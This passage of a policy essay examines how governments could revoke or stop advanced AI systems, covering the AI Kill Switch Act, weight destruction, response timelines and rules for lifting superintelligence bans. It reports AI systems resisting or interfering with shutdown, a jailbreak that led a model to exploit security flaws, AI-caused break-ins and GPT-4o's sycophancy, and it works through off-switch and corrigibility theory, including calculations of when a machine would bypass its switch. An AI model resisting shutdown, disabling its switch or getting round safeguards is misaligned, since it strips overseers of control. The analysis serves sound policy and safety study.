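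Whether gates are worthwhile despite those missed systems depends on how unsafe systems would have failed without gates. Suppose a mild early failure causes a loss of 10 units and ends the project, while a failure at full power causes a loss of 1,000. Three independent gates reduce the chance of an unsafe release from 5% to 0.625%, but those failures all come at full power, so the expected loss is 6.25. Without gates, if a share m of unsafe systems would have failed early and mildly, the expected loss is 0.05 × (10 × m + 1,000 × (1 − m)), which is below 6.25 only when m is above 88%.

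Few people on either side of the debate should expect m to be that high. MIRI thinks a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so there would be no mild warning. Those who expect gradual change foresee many small failures, but they also expect developers to fix the faults and continue. The case for doing without gates holds only if the first small failure ends the project.

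## Withdrawing permission after deployment

If an unsafe system passes every gate and is deployed, someone then has to withdraw it. People call this revocation, which can mean three different acts. A government can cancel the company's legal permission to run the system, engineers can shut down every copy, and people can try to undo what the system has already done. One of these doesn't guarantee the others. A company might keep running the system without permission, and people who learned a secret the system leaked will still know it after the system is shut down.

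A US order from June 2026 shows that withdrawing permission, stopping a model and undoing its effects are separate things. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 that led the model to find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The Commerce Department responded by placing export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored the models. The suspension went further than the order required, but neither the department nor Anthropic could take back what the models had already given to users.

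### What stopping a system requires

Cancelling a permission takes a signature. Stopping a system depends on several other things:

- Someone has to notice that something is wrong and work out which system is responsible. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that Hugging Face reported the July 2026 break-in a week before OpenAI announced that its models had caused it.
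- Someone needs the authority to order a stop and the will to use it. In June, the Commerce Department had to rely on a power meant for trade.
- Engineers have to reach every copy, which they can't do if the weights are public or a thief has them.
- People have to be able to do without the system, at least for a while.
- The system must not prevent the stop.

If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time (0.9^5). The failures are probably correlated, which would bring the figure closer to 90%. But a capable system that hid its actions, copied itself and resisted shutdown would break several conditions at once, so the failures would be concentrated in the systems that officials most needed to stop.

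US lawmakers have proposed bills that would help with some of these conditions. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and revoking their access (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Another bill deals with authority and with the switch itself.

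### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. The details below come from the sponsor's text of 13 July.

The bill applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

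The revenue test is based on past revenue, so the bill might not cover a start-up during the first year of a dangerous first product. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes it to cover only systems offered to third parties. But the duty applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", so a company that qualifies through an older product might have to meet it for every expensive model it runs. The department could settle the question when it revises the definitions, and it should, because a superintelligent system would probably be used first inside the company that built it.

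Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or uses, and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring graded measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. The mildest is throttling, which means slowing the model down or reducing its computing power or number of users. Companies could also disable one ability, suspend the whole system, shut it down, or move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

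A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

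The department can order the company to act once it has consulted the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determined that an incident "has occurred". Concealment counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt, so the order can come before any injury.

But events inside "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that a model that escapes has left the test. However, it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could easily argue that the exclusion still applies.

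A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and it must obey the order in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill doesn't specify whether that court may suspend the order while it hears the case.

Fines go up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue test would take in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the larger fine with about 15% of its revenue. The department can also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which may matter more to a company of that size than the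 fine.

Two of the smaller clauses weaken the bill. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a switch could stay broken for a month without penalty. The bill also exempts information that companies give the department from freedom of information laws. This protects trade secrets, but it would keep evidence of incidents from most of the scientists whose consensus that evidence might change.

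In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted to pass it before the new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Giella notes that President Trump has threatened to veto Democratic bills and that the Senate blocked a shutdown bill from Republican John Kennedy in September.

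Giella also reports an objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who thinks lawmakers should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. Gates said AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down, so the discussion shows how little some participants know about the technology. He is right that monitoring has to come first, since nobody stops a system without knowing that something is wrong. But companies and their customers would find it much easier to add a shutdown mechanism now than after millions of businesses rely on these systems.

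### Keeping or destroying the weights

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what the system did. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says this is to help investigators find out what happened.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British Parliament by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligence outright. After convicting someone of building or running such a system, a court would have to confiscate the weights, training data, code, hardware, research records and all backups, then order their destruction, except for anything investigators or prosecutors need. Before a conviction, ministers could issue a suspension notice to halt the work and a preservation notice to forbid anyone from deleting material. Both bills therefore begin by preserving the evidence, and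 they differ mainly in what eventually happens to it.

If the weights are kept, a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, as Anthropic's suspension was in June. Researchers can also examine the system, learn why the experts misjudged it and check whether other models share the fault. But someone may steal the weights, and a later government or a desperate company may decide to run the system again. Destroying the weights ends those dangers for that copy, but it is also irreversible, and the judgment behind it could be wrong.

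People who remember the method can train a similar system, which limits the loss from destroying a safe one by mistake. Suppose officials are 80% sure that a system they have stopped is dangerous, that retraining a safe one would take effort worth 10 units, and that a dangerous one would do 1,000 units of harm if it ever ran again. The expected loss from destroying the weights is 0.2 × 10, or 2 units. If t is the chance that someone steals or recklessly restarts the system, the expected loss from keeping the weights is 0.8 × 1,000 × t. Keeping them is then better only if t is below 0.25%. If investigators would learn something worth 20 units from the weights, the limit rises to 2.75%.

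The main reason to keep the weights is therefore that people can learn from them, and this reason weakens once they have done so. Investigators could examine the weights on isolated computers for a fixed period, and a court could then decide whether to have the weights destroyed. Neither bill sets such a period.

### Whether there is time to stop

Revocation prevents a permanent harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time until the harm is permanent

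with every time counted from the moment the harm begins. The table applies this to a slow harm and a fast one under the AI Kill Switch Act. The slow harm might be a subtle fault in software that a model writes for hospitals, which becomes too widespread to repair after a year. The fast one is a system that starts copying itself to outside computers and is out of reach after six hours.

| Stage | Slow harm | Fast harm |
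|---|---|---|
| The company notices | 210 days | 1 hour |
| The company reports on the last permitted day | 15 days | 15 days |
| The department decides | 30 days | 12 hours |
| The company and its customers carry out the order | 30 days | 1 hour |
| Total | 285 days | About 15½ days |
| The harm becomes permanent | 365 days | 6 hours |

Only the 15 days come from the bill. The 210 days match the seven months that Anthropic had evidence of one of Claude's break-ins without realizing it. The other figures are invented.

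The bill works for the slow harm, with 80 days to spare. It sensibly doesn't let appeals suspend an order. If orders took effect only after the 60 days allowed for going to court, judges would have 20 days to decide the case before it was too late. But the department can still act too late against a slow harm if nobody notices it. Safety problems with new drugs often take years to surface, and a department that heard about a faulty model after four years would be three years late. A diffuse harm may also fail to count as an incident, because if ten patients die in ten different hospitals, perhaps no one will connect the deaths.

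An average margin of 80 days also leaves a substantial chance that the response comes too late. Suppose the response takes 285 days on average and the harm takes 365 days on average to become permanent. If the two times vary independently and follow exponential distributions, which engineers often use for waiting times, the response comes first with probability 365/(365 + 285), or 56%.

For the fast harm, the reporting deadline alone is 60 times as long as the time available. Even if the company telephoned the department at once, noticing, deciding and executing would take 14 hours, which is too long. Only the company can act quickly enough, and probably only with software that stops the system automatically. The bill's most useful requirement here is a working switch, but the bill obliges the company to use it only when the department orders it to.

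Officials can gain time by acting on warning signs. Under ControlAI's draft, a minister could issue an emergency direction when a dangerous skill "is approaching" a level that threatens national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Each direction would last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after giving Parliament reasons.

The drawback of acting early is more false alarms. If stopping a system in time prevents a loss L, and stopping it does harm C whether or not the alarm is real, officials should stop it when the probability of real danger is above C/L. If the loss is 1,000 and the harm from a short suspension is 1, the threshold is 0.1%, so almost any serious warning justifies a suspension. If hospitals and banks depend on the system and the harm from suspending it is 50, the threshold is 5%. Dependence therefore makes officials wait for stronger evidence, which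 they may not have time to do. Throttling the system or disabling one ability does less harm than a shutdown, so officials could reasonably do either sooner.

### What past withdrawals show

OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in about five days. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and the model began flattering users, encouraging their doubts and anger, and urging them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good before release, although some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off.

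OpenAI had almost every advantage in reversing its change. The fault was visible in ordinary conversation, the company controlled every copy, and the earlier version was ready to take over. But restoring that version could not undo the consequences for any user who had quit a job or broken off a friendship on the model's advice.

A few months later, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend, and their protests led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI didn't retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026, when by its count about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

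OpenAI was changing its product range in August, and it might well have stuck to its decision if it had thought GPT-4o dangerous. But the withdrawal took six months even though the company had full technical control, the model did not resist, and a better replacement was available. An official who ordered the shutdown of a system that hundreds of millions of people relied on every day would face far stronger pressure.

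In December 2026 governments and companies began to speed up the much larger withdrawal of encryption methods. Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the experts who trusted these methods had been wrong from the start. The NSA, the US agency for code-breaking and secure communications, and two other government offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

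The replacements, called post-quantum standards, already exist. They are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and the new findings don't affect them. Replacing the old methods everywhere still takes years. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order from June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

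Nobody can switch encryption off in the meantime, because banking and private communication depend on it. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that a rushed change would cost far more than a planned one and could bring down important systems. The companies and the government have not said which methods are weak, with good reason, since the details would help attackers. But organisations have to decide what to replace first without knowing this, while outside experts guess.

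New encryption standards protect only the messages sent under them. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA's warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, some secrets will come out too early if x + y is greater than z, where x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old kind. If x is ten and z is six, even an overnight change would be too late for today's messages, because a spy who recorded one could read it four years before it could safely be revealed.

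The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a weak cipher doesn't act by itself. But it shows that a withdrawal can leave a large loss even if it is fully effective from then on. A superintelligent system that had handed out weapon designs or copied itself elsewhere would leave the same kind of loss.

### When a system can prevent its own shutdown

Unlike flattery or weak encryption, a capable AI system might resist being withdrawn, and theorists have tried to work out when it would have a reason to.

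In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell describe a machine whose goal is to satisfy its human overseer's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are. The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can bypass the switch and act at once, which is worth E[U], the action's average value. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce its plan and let the human decide. A human who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than either alternative, for the same reason that Arrow and Fisher's planner does at least as well by learning the facts before choosing. A machine that is unsure what the human wants therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

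The result weakens when humans make mistakes. Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 100 and a 40% chance that it is worth −100. Acting at once is worth 20, and deferring to a perfect human is worth 60. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 60 − 100e, so bypassing the switch is better once e exceeds 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the machine should defer only if the human errs less often than it would. A machine that is 99% sure an action is good should then defer only to a human who errs less than once in 100 decisions.

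A superintelligent system would usually know more about the effects of an action than its overseers, so it would have less reason to defer when they try to switch it off. If it also understood what people wanted, ignoring the switch might do no harm. It becomes dangerous if it has misunderstood what people want and is very confident about it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that programming errors can produce such a system. If the possible aims that designers give the machine don't include the right one, a human's command to shut down may no longer give it any information it considers useful, and it loses its reason to obey.

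*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues, calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down, even when its own aims give it a reason to resist. Such a system doesn't deceive or manipulate them, keeps the shutdown mechanism working or reports that it is broken, and makes sure that any new systems it builds have the same properties.

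Soares and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to specify a system that would let people shut it down. Suppose a system expects 10 units of value from finishing a task and nothing if people press the off-switch, and estimates a 20% chance that they will. Disabling the switch is then worth 2 units to it. Its designers could add a reward for being shut down, but if the reward is 12, the system gains from a shutdown and may frighten people into pressing the switch. If the reward is exactly 10, the system gets the same value whether or not anyone presses the switch. It then gains nothing by protecting the switch or building one into its successors, and it would remove the switch to save a hundredth of a unit. None of the designs the researchers examined had all the properties they wanted.

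These results apply to idealised machines that calculate the value of every action, which today's AI systems don't do. Some current models have interfered with shutdown in artificial experiments, but their developers can still stop them. A system that wants to resist does little damage if it lacks the means. If 5% of systems would resist and only 1% of those could succeed, people would fail to stop one system in 2,000. If 90% could succeed, people would fail to stop about one in 22, even though the systems' aims were no worse.

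Regulators need to be more confident that a system is safe if they may be unable to stop it after deployment. In the earlier example, operators could stop 80% of unsafe systems after 5% of a potential loss of 1,000 had occurred, and the confidence threshold was 71%. If they could stop only 20%, the expected loss from an unsafe system would be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1,000, or 810, and the threshold would rise to 810/910, or 89%. The threshold is 91% when operators can't stop any unsafe system. Regulators who count on revocation when they approve a superintelligent system therefore need separate evidence that they could stop that system.

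A switch that doesn't depend on the system's cooperation would help. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, backed by more than ten MPs from several parties, to let a British minister order data centres to shut down as a last resort. Cutting the power stops a system whatever its aims are, and officials wouldn't need to know which company was running it. A minister might hesitate, though, because the shutdown would also stop services in the same building that have nothing to do with AI. It would work only if every copy of the system was running in a data centre that the minister could order to shut down, and a system with the goal of surviving would have good reason to copy itself elsewhere first.

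## Writing a lifting rule that allows for error

Officials may be unable to stop a superintelligent system after deployment, so before anyone builds one, the rule for lifting a ban has to allow for experts' mistakes. This rule sets out when the ban ends, who decides, and whether it can be reimposed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that people who propose such limits have focused on the restrictions and given little thought to ending them.

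### How the proposed bans would end

The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets a condition for ending the ban but names nobody to judge whether it has been met. If 70% of AI researchers said in a survey that superintelligence would be safe, supporters and opponents of the ban could argue indefinitely about whether that was a broad consensus. The Statement also provides no way to reinstate the ban if scientists later stop agreeing.

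The US bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence, and their summary gives no end date for the ban and no condition for lifting it. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone could check whether the agency had published its rules, so this condition is much easier to verify than a consensus. But the agency could meet it with bad rules, before anyone had learned how to make advanced AI safe.

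Congress could still repeal the ban, as it can any law. Politicians would then decide whether the science was good enough, and they could act long before or long after scientists agreed.

The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026, is similar. None of the 42 clauses in ControlAI's draft sets an expiry date or a condition for ending the ban. Developers couldn't defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed a safety code or meant to produce benefits. The draft also defines superintelligence by what a system's capabilities would let it do to the army, the police and the government, so building a very capable design would probably still be a crime even if experts agreed it was safe.

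The draft requires regular reviews of some of the surrounding rules, but not of the ban itself. Ministers would set precautions to stop developers from improving certain dangerous AI skills, such as hacking, and would have to reassess their reasoning at least every six months. They would have to give evidence that the precautions were adequate and no more restrictive than the threats required. Parliament could easily add a review of the ban.

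The bill has little chance of becoming law, because bills from individual MPs very rarely do (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, when MPs would first debate its principles, was due on 13 November. That debate probably didn't happen, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

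Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was considering narrower measures than a ban to address risks to national security. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has since listed ten gaps in British regulation that such measures might fill, including the lack of a power to stop AI systems and the need for stronger safeguards before irreversible releases.

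### MIRI's conditions

Scher and colleagues want their international agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They leave the exact conditions open but suggest four:

- a strong research field that has successfully solved alignment problems for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
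- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a cautious global development project under international monitoring.

World leaders could add further conditions, such as progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

This list requires more than the Statement does, since a consensus alone would not be enough. Adding a record of solved problems is useful because experts can agree on an argument that later fails, and a record would require results. But while the agreement limited training, researchers would build that record on fairly weak systems, and MIRI itself doubts that success with them carries over to superintelligence.

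MIRI has published two versions of the legal text, and neither would lift the restrictions automatically once these conditions were met. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would last indefinitely. Governments would review it every three years, and any one of them could block an amendment. It omits a plan for resuming development, on the grounds that governments could agree to stop without agreeing on what should come next. MIRI's *Summary* of the later agreement describes an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any fundamental change.

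The earlier draft may have a loophole. A majority of its 15-member council could change technical limits, including how much computation developers may use to train a model. As Finke points out, raising such a limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement. The draft requires a unanimous amendment for fundamental revisions, but a series of modest increases might never look fundamental. The later version closes most of this loophole by letting either the United States or China veto a change.

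### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke imagines a five-year agreement between China and the NATO countries to limit the computation that developers may use for training. At the start, the signatories would create an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the signatories would then have to accept them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw with four months' notice.

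The model for this plan is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments committed to research on the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI advances much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the restrictions immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

Finke compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave each country, and whether past treaties have used them. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it tracks the danger poorly. Progress in safety and preparedness, which includes expert consensus, is the only condition that scores high for accuracy, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent.

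The question governments put to the experts also matters. They could ask a council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and they would be reluctant to let the council overrule them. Finke suggests they could instead give the council a list of specific problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and ask only whether researchers have solved them.

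This plan avoids asking today's experts for a standard they don't yet have, but it handles deadlock in a risky way. Extending the limit seems to require the signatories' agreement, so if they disagreed about everything, the limit would end. Continued ignorance would then be enough to end the restrictions, as it would have been under the 2023 pause. Finke allows a variation in which a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone, which would make deadlock less likely.

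| Proposal | What ends the ban or limit | Who decides | How it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named | No provision |
| Sanders and Casar | No condition in the summary, but Congress could repeal the ban | Congress | A new law |
| ControlAI draft | No condition, but Parliament could repeal the ban | Parliament | A new law |
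| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | An amendment that no party rejects | All parties | Another treaty or amendment |
| MIRI's later agreement | An amendment by consensus | The executive council, initially the United States and China | Another agreement or amendment |
| Finke | Agreed conditions, or expiry after five years | The signatories, advised by a new organisation | No provision |

None of these proposals includes a special procedure for restoring a ban if the experts withdraw their verdict.

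### Provisions for a mistaken verdict

A government could require the consensus to last for some time before the ban ended. Suppose researchers found half of the remaining discoverable mistakes each year after a verdict. They would find 75% of all discoverable mistakes in a two-year wait. If the median time to discovery were 4.2 years, as it was for the first safety events with new drugs, they would find only 28% in the same period.

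Some mistakes will come to light only after deployment, however long the wait. Suppose experts were wrong 5% of the time and researchers could discover 60% of those mistakes beforehand, with a median discovery time of one year. If a verdict survived a two-year wait, the chance that it was wrong would fall to 2.8%. An unlimited wait would reduce it only to 2.1%. Waiting also achieves little unless people keep looking for faults, so governments should pay researchers to do this, and should restart the waiting period if developers change the method.

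Another safeguard is to make permission expire unless officials renew it. Existing proposals mostly put the expiry date on restrictions. ControlAI's emergency directions lapse after six months unless renewed, and Finke's agreement ends after five years. If each renewal had a 30% chance of deadlock, a ban that needed renewing would survive three rounds only 34% of the time, even if nobody had learned anything new. If permission expired instead, a deadlock would bring the ban back, and the companies would have to make the case for starting again.

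Permission that expires is most useful while a company is still training or studying a system in confinement. After deployment, refusing to renew permission amounts to revoking it, which fails if the operators can't stop the system. Officials may also renew permission out of habit, so a company should have to present new evidence each time.

Governments could also make it easier to restore the ban than to lift it. Suppose a panel of 15 experts can lift the ban with 12 votes, so four doubters can prevent it. If restoring the ban took a simple majority, permission could continue with the support of only eight experts, far fewer than the 12 needed to lift the ban. If four votes could restore the ban, permission would last only as long as the consensus did. But a single expert who kept changing sides could then turn the ban on and off, so requiring five or six votes might work better.

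MIRI's drafts contain a limited version of this idea. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the head of the new agency could change the limits on training immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it. In the later agreement that MIRI summarises, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep such a change, so either could let a tighter limit lapse.

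Finally, a law could list findings that restore the ban automatically. These might include proof that a model had sabotaged a shutdown, evidence that models could recognise the tests the verdict relied on, or a failed attempt to repeat a key safety experiment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less automatic system, in which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. An automatic rule leaves officials less room to explain away unfavourable findings, but it can't cover failures that nobody foresaw.

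The list would also have to be narrow. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them involving malicious actors. A rule that reacted to any incident would restore the ban about once a day. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents deliberately. Each finding on the list should therefore concern the reasons for the verdict, and independent investigators should confirm it.

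### Keeping a return to the ban possible

Critics might prefer to delay any ban and keep only the ability to impose one later. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* considers and rejects this option, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues think a halt is easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists. They add that governments probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet but may build them once they recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power.

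These are good reasons to prepare early, and they also apply to a ban that has ended. If governments lifted a ban and then changed their minds two years later, they would find more chips, more trained models and perhaps more secret facilities than when they started. Methods would also have improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, developers would need only a ninth as much, so governments would have to cut the limit from 10^24 operations to about 1.1 × 10^23 to restore the old level of protection.

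If a ban might have to be restored, monitoring needs to continue after it is lifted. Inspectors would still track chips and visit data centres, and companies would still report large training runs. This costs money and preserves surveillance powers that many people would want to abolish along with the ban. Without the monitoring, however, a clause that restores the ban may have no practical effect.

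The table separates proposals in the sources from inferences about how to adapt them.

| Provision | Mistake it guards against | Main weakness | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus must last for a set time | New evidence soon overturns the verdict | Some faults appear only after deployment | Inference, although Scher and colleagues propose a years-long record of solved problems |
| Permission expires unless renewed | Officials can't agree or stop paying attention | It can't recall a system beyond control | Inference that reverses the expiry rules of ControlAI and Finke |
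| Restoring the ban takes fewer votes than lifting it | Permission outlasts the consensus | The ban may return on a false alarm | Inference, with a limited precedent in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
| Named findings restore the ban automatically | Officials explain away bad results | Nobody can list every failure in advance | Inference, although Scholefield and colleagues propose a power to pause |
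| Inspections continue after the ban ends | Governments can no longer enforce a restored ban | Cost and continued surveillance | Inference from Scher and colleagues' case for an early halt |

### Whether the condition can ever be met

Every provision that makes it safer to lift a ban also makes the ban less likely to be lifted. Critics object that a ban with a condition nobody can meet is permanent, and that its supporters should defend it as such. This is a serious objection to the Statement, since honest experts may never agree on the safety of something nobody has built. As Bostrom warned, each generation of officials could also find its own reasons to wait a little longer.

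Long lists of conditions make the problem worse. Suppose each of the four conditions from Scher and colleagues had a 70% chance of being met within 20 years. If the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all four in that time would be 24%, and adding four more of the same difficulty would reduce it to 6%. Progress on one condition would probably help with others, so the true figures would be higher. But a government that keeps adding worthy goals to a lifting rule can easily make the ban permanent by accident.

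Supporters of a ban can reply that legislators are free to repeal it, which is a good answer for a national law but a weaker one for a treaty. Finke quotes the general rules of treaty law, under which countries can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If the text has no clause about ending or leaving, a country can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A country can appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances only under strict conditions. One government could therefore keep a treaty in force after nearly everyone else had accepted that superintelligence was safe.

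Supporters can also say that a condition may go unmet because developers haven't found a safe method, in which case the ban is working as intended. To show that this is the reason, they should state in advance what evidence would satisfy them. A specific test makes the condition easier to meet, but it also raises the risk of lifting the ban too soon. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers in ten test cases. No tester succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the first trial had been the condition for lifting a ban, the ban would have ended before the public challenge revealed the system's weaknesses.

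A government could reduce this danger by starting a waiting period once a specific test is passed and lifting the ban only if the result survives open challenge during that period. Developers would have a definite goal, and critics would have a fixed time to try to overturn the result.

A ban may also outlast its reasons because some people benefit from it. Finke expects companies to spend heavily to meet a condition whether or not their systems are safe, and notes that others might spend money to keep an unnecessary agreement in force. A country behind in AI, for example, would have reason to keep the leaders from advancing. MIRI's review conferences offer limited protection because *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has them check whether governments are fulfilling the treaty's purposes rather than whether the treaty is still necessary.

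The six-monthly review in ControlAI's draft suggests a better safeguard. If ministers had to publish evidence that the ban was no stricter than the danger required, scientists could challenge outdated reasons for it. The ban would stay in force during the review, so a deadlock wouldn't end it, but officials would find it harder to keep the ban without explaining why.

### Whether countries would keep to a ban

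Whatever lifting rule a ban has, it can still end because a country leaves or cheats. Finke examined the exit clauses of major treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for declaring the treaty's purpose achieved. The clauses mostly deal with countries that want to leave early. Many let a country withdraw when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the country itself decides whether that has happened.

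The results have been mixed. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, but no other country has used that treaty's exit clause. No country has left the Montreal Protocol. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START, which limited their nuclear arsenals, days before it would have expired. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since ended.

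A simple model shows when a country would benefit from keeping to a ban. Suppose two countries can each build superintelligence or halt. The first to build a safe system gains 100 units and the other loses 50. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. If either builds, there is a chance p of a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000 units. If both halt, neither gains or loses.

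A country that is certain its rival will halt does better by halting too if p is above about 9%. This is the same confidence threshold as in the earlier example, because the gain and loss are the same. But if the rival is certain to build, the country does better by building too, since halting would not make the catastrophe less likely and building gives it a chance of being first. Each country may therefore want a shared ban and still refuse to halt alone.

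| Believed chance of catastrophe | Best choice if the rival is certain to halt | Chance of cheating at which halting stops being best |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | Never best |
| 10% | Halt | 13% |
| 20% | Halt | 67% |
| 50% | Halt | 92% |

These figures assume that a second builder doesn't add to the danger. If a race made catastrophe more likely, countries would have a stronger reason to halt. In the table, beliefs about the danger seem to matter at least as much as inspections. A government that puts the risk at 50% would keep to a ban despite strong suspicions about its rival, while one that puts it at 10% would need nearly complete confidence in the inspectors.

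Finke argues that fear of nuclear war helped persuade countries to accept unusually intrusive inspections, and notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that governments can prepare in the meantime by exchanging information and testing verification methods.

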